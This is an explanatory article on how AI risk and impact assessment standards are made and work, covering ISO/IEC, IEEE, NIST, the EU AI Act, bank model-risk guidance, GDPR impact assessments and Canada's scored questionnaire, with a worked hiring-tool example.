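# Standards for assessing the risks and impacts of deployed AI systems

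## What a standard is, and what it means to assess risk and impact

A technical standard is a document in which interested parties write down an agreed way of doing something, so that others can do it the same way. Most standards deal with things like plugs, helmets and pressure vessels. Since about 2020, several standards organisations have also been developing methods for judging how an AI system could affect people and society once it is in use. They call this risk assessment or impact assessment, depending on the document, and the two terms overlap but are not identical.

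The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) define a standard as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The organisations behind the AI documents differ a good deal in whose consensus counts.

### Who writes standards, and how

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, develops standards through its Standards Association (IEEE SA). *IEEE Standards Development Process* (IEEE SA, 2022) describes two methods. Under the individual method, experts represent only themselves and have one vote each. Under the entity method, the members are companies, universities or government bodies, and each has one vote, so a very large firm has no more votes than a small university. Voters must also classify themselves, for example as producers, users or general interest, and IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* limits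 each class to a third of the voting group.

Countries belong to ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) through one national standards body each. The two organizations' joint subcommittee on AI is SC 42. The experts who draft a text act independently, according to ISO, but the national bodies cast the votes.

CEN and CENELEC, the European equivalents, write AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. They have 43 national members in 34 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*. Votes are weighted by population, according to *How we work*, a page by CEN's committee on transport systems, CEN/TC 278. Members give up more freedom over their national standards than ISO's members do. They stop national work on a topic while a European standard is being developed, and afterwards they must adopt it and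 withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress ordered it to produce the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary to use. NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, but it issued the final text on its own authority.

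AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* divides the usual path into proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and later review. The current ISO and IEC procedures, which ISO/IEC (2026) set out, put numbers on most of these steps:

1. The committee's participating countries vote on a proposal, normally for 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts.
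2. The experts write a working draft.
3. A committee draft goes to the committee's national members for 8 to 16 weeks of comment.
4. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote for 12 weeks on an enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the committee then makes technical changes, a final draft normally goes to a six-week vote with the same majorities, and publication follows.

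Consensus here means that no important group with a stake in the standard continues to oppose it on a substantial issue. The committee's leaders judge whether consensus has been reached, and an objector has no veto.

At the IEEE, the proposal is a project authorisation request (PAR), which states the title, scope, purpose and need of the planned document. The working group has four years from the PAR's approval. Drafting usually takes from six months to more than three years, and balloting another six months to a year or more. A text needs 75% approval to pass. The drafters must record how they handled every comment, and unresolved objections go back to the whole voting group with the objector's name attached, so others can reconsider their votes.

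Outsiders can influence a standard mainly at the draft stage. ISO's national members show the enquiry draft to interested people in their own countries and base their vote on the comments. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* describes a similar public enquiry, after which a draft without full approval is revised and put to a second weighted vote. In both systems, a charity or trade union that wants a sentence changed generally has to persuade a national body first.

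### Types of document and what gives them force

IEEE SA reserves the word "standard" for documents with mandatory requirements. A recommended practice presents the procedures the IEEE prefers, and a guide suggests alternative approaches without clearly recommending one. IEEE SA can issue any of these for up to three years of trial use.

ISO and IEC give some of the same words their own meanings. Their Guides contain advice about standardisation itself, much of it for the committees that draft standards. Their Technical Reports are purely informative. A committee might publish survey results in one, but not requirements or even recommendations.

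Within a document, the verbs matter more than the title. "Shall" marks a requirement, which users must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out other options. ISO and IEC also insist that requirements be objectively verifiable, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A clause requiring an AI tool to be "adequately fair" would presumably break the same rule, which suggests how hard it is to write requirements in this field. An International Standard may consist largely of advice. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) is an International Standard, and its introduction describes the contents as guidance.

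These documents are binding only when something outside them requires compliance. Most simply, a buyer can write the standard into a purchase contract, which then binds the seller to follow it.

Legislation can give a standard legal effect. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request, and about 30% of CEN and CENELEC's standards began with such a request. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers. The company can still prove compliance another way. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that documents containing only guidance cannot provide this presumption. The choice between "shall" and "should" in a standard therefore has legal consequences.

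An auditor checks an organisation against a management system standard, which covers how the organisation runs its processes. Certification creates commercial pressure because customers may refuse to deal with suppliers who lack it.

A court may also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a German periodical on occupational safety standards, warn drafting committees that this can happen even with non-mandatory content. Judges or contract partners may decide that a company knew of the content and had to observe it. How far a court would go depends on the country and the case, but a company that ignores every "should" in a standard takes a legal risk.

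### An invented example

A hypothetical example helps explain the terms used in assessment. An employer receives 10,000 job applications a year, ranks them with an AI tool bought from a vendor, and interviews 1,000 people.

| | Applications | Interviews | Interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,000 | 660 | 11% |
| Women | 4,000 | 340 | 8.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The women's interview rate is 0.77 times the men's. If the employer held the same 1,000 interviews at equal rates, 400 women would get one, 60 more than did. The cause could be the tool, the applicants' qualifications or what the recruiters did with the ranking. The counts do not show which, or identify 60 particular women who lost out.

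The tool's vendor and the employer share responsibility here. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definitions of their roles under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The vendor is therefore the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the employer had commissioned the tool and run it under its own name, it would be both.

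The provider also defines the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the vendor sells the ranking as an aid to recruiters, but busy recruiters just interview the top 1,000, that may count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning a departure from the intended purpose that anyone familiar with human behaviour could have expected.

### Hazard, harm and risk

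Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety, where the common source is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on who is exposed to the hazard, whether a harmful event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the damage. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after protective measures are taken.

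One possible hazard in the hiring case is a scoring rule that marks down breaks in employment. People with such breaks are exposed to it when they apply. The harmful event is a rank below the cut-off, and applicants who don't know about the rule can do little to avoid it. If recruiters reread a sample of the low-ranked applications and reinstate some good candidates, the remaining chance of a wrongful rejection is the residual risk.

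A lost interview, however, is not a harm under Guide 51's definition, because it injures nobody's health and damages no property. The EU's AI Act keeps almost the same formula for risk, but legislators meant the law to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The JRC therefore lists fundamental rights among the new elements that AI brings to product-safety methods. NIST goes further and counts harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the planet.

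*Impact* is broader than harm. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI framework, impacts are the consequences of an AI system, good or bad. The hours recruiters save and the quicker answers applicants get are both impacts.

### Two meanings of risk

Product safety specialists and EU legislators use "risk" to mean possible harm. Many managers use the definition in ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre regards these two meanings as fundamentally different and found in 2024 that international AI standards tended towards the second.

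In the hiring case, the two ways of measuring risk can give different results. Suppose the employer wants to fill its posts with capable people, spend less on recruitment and stay out of court. The posts get filled, the tool saves money, and few rejected applicants will complain because they do not know that software ranked them. By that measure, the risk is low and the employer should keep the tool as it is. But the risk of harm to people looks high, because if the tool is causing the gap, dozens of women will probably miss an interview every year, and for some of them the loss will be serious.

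The same remedy can lower risk in one of these two senses and raise it in the other. Suppose the employer tells every rejected applicant how the ranking works and offers to have a person review the application. This lowers the risk to applicants, who can now get mistakes corrected, but raises the risk to the employer's objectives by making complaints and lawsuits more likely.

The two answers would be closer if the employer made fair treatment one of its objectives. The managers' definition allows this but doesn't require it.

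The documents also differ on how to decide how much risk is too much. In Guide 51, the tolerable level depends on the current values of society. NIST's measure of risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, including consequences for outsiders. But NIST defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or other actor to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Under that definition, an employer would set the limit on risks whose harm would fall mostly on job applicants.

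### Testing a model and assessing a system

In a hiring system, the model is the trained component that turns an application into a score. The system also includes the software around the model, and the system's effects depend on the people who use it and on the setting. A vendor can test the model alone by comparing its scores for past applications with the judgement of experienced recruiters. NIST accepts that such laboratory measurements yield insights, but warns that they may differ from the risks that emerge in real use.

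One reason is that the same model can produce different ratios between men's and women's interview rates depending on the employer's cut-off, which the vendor may not know. If the tool's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for men and women, and the employer interviews the top 1,000, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) between the average scores is enough to produce interview rates of 11% and 8.5%. A vendor comparing averages might well call that gap small. If the employer interviewed the top 5,000 instead, the same scores would give rates of roughly 52% and 47%, and the ratio would rise from 0.77 to 0.89.

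An assessor who looks at the system in its setting therefore has to ask about the cut-off, who applies, and whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking. NIST adds that the people harmed are not always the users. Here the recruiters use the tool, but the applicants are the ones who may be harmed. NIST also calls for a human baseline. If recruiters working without the tool had produced a ratio of 0.70, then 0.77 would be an improvement, though still a shortfall. The AI Act calls trials that come closer to actual use "testing in real-world conditions", meaning temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

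### Risk assessment and impact assessment

In Guide 51, a risk assessment has two parts. The assessor first identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each, then judges whether that risk exceeds the tolerable level. If it does, the designer reduces the risk and the assessor repeats the assessment. The designer tries remedies in a fixed order, starting with a safer design and then guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last because people may not follow it. In the hiring case, the vendor would have to try changing a faulty scoring rule before relying on a warning in the manual.

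An impact assessment is a documented study of how a system and its foreseeable uses may benefit or harm individuals, groups and society. The contents list of ISO/IEC 42005 includes headings for intended and unintended uses, the deployment environment, the people directly affected, and benefits and harms. For the hiring tool, the assessor would record the time saved, the 60 fewer interviews for women and the 60 more for men, and would probably ask applicants' representatives what else they had noticed.

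The two kinds of study are linked in practice, since ISO/IEC expect an organisation to use what it learns about impacts on people in its overall risk assessment. The contents list of ISO/IEC 42005 also has a heading for setting thresholds. Still, an employer could describe the shortfall of 60 accurately without deciding whether it is acceptable. To decide that, it needs a limit, preferably one it set before it saw the figures.

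## Methods borrowed from banking, privacy law and government, 2011 to 2020

People drafting the first AI standards could draw on several older methods. Since 2000, US regulators had advised banks on how to test their statistical models. Governments had studied the environmental effects of large projects since the 1970s, and from 2018 EU law required many organisations to assess how their use of personal data could harm people. In 2019 Canada's government introduced a questionnaire for its own automated systems and set in advance the scores that would trigger stricter rules.

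### Model risk in banks

A bank might use a model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. If the model is wrong, the bank lends to the wrong people or sets aside too little money for losses. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how banks should deal with this problem. Bankers usually call this guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number.

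The regulators defined model risk as the potential for bad consequences when a bank bases decisions on model outputs that are incorrect or misused. Even a model that works as designed can carry a high risk if the bank applies it to a new product or customers start to behave differently.

The main safeguard is validation, generally by people who neither built the model nor use it and who have no stake in the result. It has three parts:

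1. Reviewers examine the model's theory, data and assumptions. They change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs jump, and try extreme values to find out where the model stops working.
2. Once the model is in use, staff keep checking the data and code, compare its outputs with those of other models, and track how often employees override it. If overrides are frequent, or regularly improve the results, the model probably needs revision.
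3. The bank compares the model's predictions with what later happened. In back-testing, it does this for a period whose data the developers did not use.

Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. If defaults were independent of each other, chance alone would rarely move the actual number more than about 30 away from the prediction. If 260 borrowers default, the bank should look for a cause, which might be an error in the model or a recession that hit many borrowers at once.

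The regulators wanted banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material change. They also asked for an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired. The inventory should record each model's purpose, the restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned validation. Such a list makes it easier for a bank to see when several of its models rest on the same doubtful assumption.

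The Federal Reserve and OCC based this approach on a principle they called "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need incentives to find faults, the competence to recognise them, and enough influence that managers act on the findings. The regulators did not think a model's users could fill this role alone, since users seldom question a result that benefits them. For instance, recruiters who are happy with the people they hire have little reason to ask which candidates the ranking tool left out.

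SR 11-7 is probably the most thorough of the older methods, but the regulators designed it to protect banks. The consequences they listed were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. If a model wrongly turns down good borrowers from one neighbourhood, the bank loses some interest, but the borrowers may lose the chance to buy a home. The third part of validation can also miss this error, because the bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Employers similarly don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

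Another difficulty is that the definition of a model covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. This fits systems that score credit or rank job applicants much better than it fits chatbots that write answers.

On 17 April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and the model inventory, but much of it is less strict. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the annual review, narrowed the definition of model risk to adverse financial consequences, and stated that failing to follow the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe or breaks the law.

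The agencies also left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance, saying that both are new and changing quickly. The best-known method for checking models in banking therefore doesn't currently cover the AI systems that have spread fastest since 2023, and banks must rely on their general risk management for these. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

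### Studying the effects before the decision

Environmental impact assessment begins with the harm a project could do to people outside the organization running it. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency planning a major project, such as a dam, had to describe its likely environmental effects and the alternatives before deciding. Rules issued in 1978 required agencies to publish a draft and respond to public comments. Many other countries adopted similar laws.

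AI assessment took two ideas from this: study the effects while the plan can still be changed, and let the people affected comment. It also inherited a weakness. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act requires an agency to study the harm but does not forbid it to go ahead. A dam is also easier to assess than software because it stays in one place, the people at risk mostly live nearby, and it isn't replaced with a new version every few months.

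Privacy law brought the idea closer to AI. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article names three cases in which this duty always applies:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, where the resulting decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them
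- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, or of criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

For other cases, Europe's data protection authorities published nine warning signs in 2017, including scoring people, combining datasets and using data about vulnerable people. They advised that any two usually make an assessment necessary. An employer in the EU that ranks 10,000 applications with an AI tool would almost certainly need one.

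In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. Where appropriate, it must ask the people concerned, or their representatives, for their views. It must review the assessment at least when the risk changes.

Article 36 adds a duty that has no equivalent in SR 11-7. An organisation must consult the data protection regulator before it starts the processing if the risk would remain high despite the measures it takes. The regulator normally has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing.

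The organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high, and the GDPR gives no scale for this, which weakens the process. An employer that rates its own residual risk as moderate does not have to contact the regulator. It also has no general duty to publish the assessment, so outsiders may never learn how it reached that rating. The duty to assess applies only when personal data is used. Software that directs police patrols using only crime totals per district could affect every resident without triggering an assessment.

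### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government tried to replace some of this discretion with a scale. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, officials began a white paper on AI in October 2016, with help from academics and civil society groups, and started drafting binding rules a year later. More than 100 people from federal departments and agencies attended a workshop in January 2018, and the drafters consulted the Privacy Commissioner's office that September.

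Public distrust was one motive for Canada's assessment tool. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2018), an early proposal for the tool, cited a poll in which only 22% of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms in personnel decisions, and 30% in decisions about access to government support, such as employment insurance.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run. The directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about a person or business, such as whether to grant a benefit. It applies even when an official makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive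 on Automated Decision-Making*.

A department answers the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before the system goes into use, then publishes the final result. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risk. The points add up to a raw impact score:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
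|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and ecosystems, including how long the effects would last and whether they would be reversible. The data questions include whether the system uses personal information and how sensitive that information is.

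Another 41 questions produce a mitigation score of up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as data quality checks, audit trails, ways to appeal and privacy protection.

If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. At 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level, and the level determines what the department must do. These were the main differences in the directive's 2023 text:

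| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

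The experts can be academics, government specialists or contractors, among others. The department must publish their review or a summary of it before the system goes into use. Under the 2023 text, the department could instead publish a description of the system in a peer-reviewed journal.

Other duties increase with the level. A level I system needs no special public notice. At level II the department must tell people in plain language that it uses automation, and from level III it must also publish information about the system. Staff training goes from none at level I to recurring courses at level IV, with a check that employees completed them. At the lowest level the department need only publish a general explanation of common decisions, but at the highest levels it must give anyone refused a benefit an explanation of their own case.

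Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, testing for bias before launch, monitoring outcomes and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

The government amended the directive again in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had proposed public notice at every level and approval by a senior official even at levels I and II.

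One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how little the lowest level could require. A system used in handling claims had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low to qualify for a deduction from the raw score. The system was still rated level I, so the department did not have to obtain an expert review or give notice.

### What the scoring rule does

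Suppose a department plans a system with a raw score of 78% of the maximum, about 132 points. That puts it in level IV. If the department's safeguards earn at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score:

78% × 0.85 = 66.3%

The system is now at level III, so the department needs one outside expert instead of two, and its own head can approve the system instead of the Treasury Board. A human must still make the final decision.

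There is a reasonable case for this rule. It encourages departments to add safeguards early, and the discount is too small to move the most worrying systems, those with raw scores above about 88%, out of level IV. But raw scores from 76% to about 88%, which make up half of the level IV range, can all drop to level III.

The deduction is also all or nothing. The department in the example gets no deduction with 61 mitigation points and the full 15% with 62. One extra point, perhaps for a single additional document, can therefore determine whether ministers have to approve the system.

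The deduction also does not depend on whether the safeguards address the main danger. A department can earn it through good privacy protection and record-keeping even when the main danger is that the system makes too many mistakes about disabled applicants. It could also earn the deduction with no points for consultation, because the other measures are worth up to 67 points.

Adding up points has a similar effect on the raw score, because low scores in other areas can offset a very serious impact on people. A system that scored the maximum on all 20 impact questions and zero elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is level II. One that scored zero on the data questions and the maximum everywhere else would reach 67%, which is still level III. Real systems are unlikely to score this way, since those with severe effects will usually score points in other areas too.

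Kaye (2025) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the Treasury Board set the points by weighing each question's significance against the others, and cautions that attempts to quantify AI risk have their own problems. The points reflect what officials consider important. They don't measure how often a type of system harms people, so a score of 60% does not mean twice the expected harm of 30%.

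The weights also change between versions, so scores from different years are hard to compare. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had a maximum raw score of 126, and its section about the system had one question, worth no points. That section now has nine questions worth 17 points.

A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. It isn't cautious for questions about risk, where not knowing the answer lowers the score. A department that has never checked whether a system's effects are reversible could end up in a lower level than one that checked and found they aren't.

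Despite these faults, the questionnaire is easier to check than a free-form assessment, because anyone can read the questions, recalculate the score and see which duties follow. An employer writing a data protection impact assessment can call a risk "moderate" without defining the term. A Canadian department must apply the published thresholds, although it still answers the questions itself. The score is best used to decide how much scrutiny a system should get, and expert reviewers then need to check whether the answers are right.

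### What was still missing in 2020

None of these methods dealt fully with models that change after release. SR 11-7 came closest, with continuous monitoring and fresh validation after material changes. Canadian departments had to update an assessment on a schedule and when a system's function or scope changed. But a vendor can retrain a model on new data without changing either, and the new version may immediately treat some people differently. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies later listed periodic review and the governance of data and models among the directive's challenges.

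Assessments could also easily miss effects on groups. In the hiring example, only a comparison of men's and women's interview rates reveals the gap, and Article 35 doesn't specify that comparison. Comparing rates by ethnic origin is harder still, because the GDPR restricts the use of the data an employer would need. Canada asked about effects on communities from the start, but according to Kaye, it didn't require departments to evaluate effects on particular populations until a 2023 update, which told them to take account of factors such as gender, age, disability and race.

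For systems bought from a vendor, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to demand test results and a clear account of the product's limits, and to validate their own use of it. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs and compare the outputs with another model's. Canada's directive reserved the government's right to access and test proprietary software. A firm with 50 employees usually can't insist on such terms the way a large bank or a national government can. Yet the GDPR places the duty to assess on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is normally the customer.

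Finally, assessment results did not carry over from one sector to another. A vendor selling the same ranking tool to an American bank, a French hospital and a Canadian ministry could face three different assessments. The bank could request validation evidence, mainly to assess its own potential losses. The hospital could ask questions for a data protection assessment, which would focus mainly on the rights of the people whose data it used. The ministry could use a scored questionnaire and look mainly at the points total. In 2020, an IEEE initiative that cited SR 11-7 took up the search for a common framework.

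## The IEEE's common framework and recommended practices, 2016 to 2026

The IEEE's work on risk assessment grew out of its work on ethics. In 2016 its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a group of experts from several fields, published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of principles for people who build AI. The group asked readers for comments, released a second version in 2017 and finished what it called the first edition in March 2019. Its principles include respect for human rights, transparency, accountability and concern for human well-being.

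Principles like these are hard to apply. An employer that believes in accountability and well-being may still not know whether to keep a tool that ranks job applications. So the IEEE started a series of more practical documents, numbered from P7000 upwards, where the P marks an unfinished project. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says the series aims to turn the principles of *Ethically Aligned Design* into guidelines that industry can use. The topics included transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias, children's data and facial recognition.

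By August 2021, the IEEE had published only one of 13 planned documents, according to *AI at work* (2021). This was IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI affects human well-being. In *IEEE 7010* (2020), Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, four of the people who worked on it, explained that they had chosen assessment because companies may adopt a design process they presume is ethical and then never check what the product does to people. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) also recommends impact assessment as a way to close the gap between principles and practice, with IEEE 7010 as the model.

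### The risk and impact initiative of 2020

On 4 June 2020, a month after publishing IEEE 7010, the IEEE approved a second effort, which started from risk instead of well-being. Its founding document is the IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Risk and Impact Framework Initiative* (2020). The contact person was Rumman Chowdhury, then at the consulting firm Accenture.

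The group planned to study how finance, cybersecurity and other fields assess risk, identify where those methods were inadequate for AI, and then design an AI assessment that would show how risky a system was and how to reduce the risk. As related work, the proposal listed SR 11-7, the European Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI, Brazil's data protection law, and draft guidance on AI audits from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

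The IEEE ran the initiative under its Industry Connections programme, in which groups do the preparatory work that may lead to a standard. They get two years at a time and can propose PARs, but they can't issue standards themselves. This group promised three things by June 2022:

- a master document on AI risk assessment, with chapters on finance, cybersecurity, human resources, pharmaceuticals and health care, autonomous vehicles, and the public sector
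- at least two PARs to standardise the methods in that document
- several webinars and live events

A vendor selling one ranking tool to a bank, a hospital and a ministry would have found a chapter for each customer and another for hiring. If the chapters had shared a core, the vendor might have needed to answer the common questions only once. But the plan focused heavily on banking. The proposal described end users as banking clients, and most of the people it meant to invite were bankers, their consultants, financial regulators and representatives of bank customers. For the other sectors, it specified only "similar demographics".

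The group expected its PARs to lead to recommended practices or guides rather than standards. The proposal doesn't explain why. Schiff and colleagues say IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice because people still knew little about AI's effects on well-being, especially how to assess them inside an organisation. That reason would also fit the risk initiative, since it is hard to write requirements for a method before working out what it should contain.

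Another goal was to coordinate with leading policy makers around the world. *Ethically Aligned Design* had been published as a request for input, and the group planned to publish its own documents the same way. It expected at least 30 to 40 active members within a year of its first executive committee meeting. The proposal named 14 initial participants, but only six had confirmed. They were from Accenture, New York University, the City of New York, OpenAI, Microsoft and Secure Justice, a civil liberties group. Seven others had only been invited, including people from the ICO, Bank of America, HSBC, DeepMind and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The proposal gave no status for the remaining participant, from IBM.

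The initiative drew on banking methods and was meant to influence regulators, but as far as the list shows, it began with one city official and no one from a bank or national regulator. Members represented only themselves, so the official's participation would not have committed the City of New York to anything the group agreed.

No public record appears to show that the initiative delivered its master document or its PARs, by June 2022 or later. The IEEE Standards Association's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Approved Meeting Minutes* (2021) list a status report from the group on 8 June 2021, but the report itself is on an internal site. It's also unclear how the initiative ended, though the committee's minutes usually note when a group expires, closes or graduates to a standards project. In December 2024, for example, they recorded that a group on the ethics of extended reality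 had graduated (IEEE Standards Association, 2024). A sister initiative on well-being was still reporting in the 2023 minutes and came up for renewal in the 2024 minutes (IEEE Standards Association, 2023, 2024).

Some work may not be visible to outsiders. In November 2021, the IEEE Standards Association reminded the leaders of all such groups to keep their minutes and work products available to committee members who asked for them, a much weaker duty than publishing them. By then the search for a common framework had partly moved to NIST, which had begun writing a risk framework on which the IEEE Standards Association (2021) sent comments.

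### How IEEE 7010 works

The IEEE Standards Association published IEEE 7010 in 2020 and offers it as a free download (*IEEE 7010-2020*, 2020). The standard defines well-being as the lasting physical, mental and social flourishing of people and communities whose economic needs are met in a thriving natural environment. It divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (moods and emotions), community, culture, economy, education, environment, government, health, human settlements, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work.

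The intended users are organisations that design, deploy, buy or evaluate AI. Schiff and colleagues describe five activities:

1. The organisation answers five questions about the system: what it is, what need it meets, who its intended and unintended users are, who else it might affect, and how likely its good and bad effects are and what to do about them. Staff then interview users and other affected people, or hold focus groups, and revise their answers.
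2. It builds a dashboard of indicators, which are measurable signs of well-being. For each one it records the source, the reason for choosing it, the domain and any changes it has made. Changes are often necessary because many established indicators describe whole countries.
3. It plans what data to collect, from whom, by what method and how often. It collects baseline data on the people the system will affect and on a statistically similar group, then repeats the measurements once the system is in use.
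4. It looks for changes over time and differences between the groups, as well as uses that nobody expected, and improves the system accordingly.
5. It repeats the process, refining the dashboard and the data collection as it learns, and can report the results to the public.

The comparison group is the most valuable part of this design. If applicants become more anxious after an employer introduces a tool, the cause might be the tool or a recession. Similar applicants at firms without the tool would show the effect of the recession alone.

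The range of domains is also unusual. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* contrasts it with approaches that deal mainly with bias and algorithmic transparency. For example, a developer of self-driving cars who works through the domains might notice that the cars could increase air pollution, which a bias test would not reveal.

Activity 4 is weaker. IEEE 7010 does not specify every action an organisation should take when the data show harm, because the right response depends on the product and the circumstances. The organisation therefore has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

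### IEEE 7010 and the hiring tool

Suppose the employer from the earlier example applies IEEE 7010 to its ranking tool. In the first activity, it would list the recruiters as users and the 10,000 applicants as the main group affected. It would talk to people in both groups, ideally including rejected applicants. They could mention things the employer's records don't show, such as never learning that software had ranked them.

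The employer might then choose indicators like these:

| Domain | Indicator | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Interview rates for men and women | The employer's records |
| Economy | Weeks without work after applying | Follow-up survey |
| Government, which includes human rights | Share of applicants who know how to challenge a decision | Follow-up survey |
| Psychological well-being | Score on an established anxiety questionnaire | Surveys before and after the decision |
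| Satisfaction with life | Rating from 0 to 10 | Surveys before and after the decision |

The interview rates would immediately show that women received 60 fewer interviews than they would have at equal rates. Determining whether the tool caused the shortfall is harder, and the baseline and comparison group help with that.

Suppose the employer had the same number of male and female applicants the year before it bought the tool, and women fell 20 interviews short. The shortfall has therefore grown by 40. A similar employer without the tool also started with a shortfall of 20, but its shortfall grew only to 25. The change that the tool might explain is:

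(60 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 35 interviews

The estimate of 35 is weak evidence against the tool because it is calculated from four yearly counts, each of which varies by chance. With numbers of this size, chance typically moves a single count by about 15 interviews and the final estimate by about 30. The employer can be far more confident that the gap itself is real, because a shortfall of 60 is about four times the typical variation in a single count.

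Schiff and colleagues accept that it is hard to link changes in well-being to a particular AI product, but argue that organisations should improve the method rather than abandon it. That seems right. In this case, the employer could collect several years of data or, better, have recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the ranking.

The broader indicators would probably be less useful. If losing an interview lowered the life satisfaction of each of those 60 women by a full point on the ten-point scale, a large effect, the average for all 4,000 women who applied would fall by only 0.015 points. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by about two points, chance alone would move the applicants' average by about 0.03 points, even if every woman answered the survey. The employer would see no effect and might conclude that the tool was harmless.

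General well-being surveys are better at detecting small effects on many people, such as a stressful application process, than serious effects on a few. An employer using IEEE 7010 should therefore put direct counts of interviews and jobs on its dashboard first, and use the surveys to look for problems it hadn't thought of.

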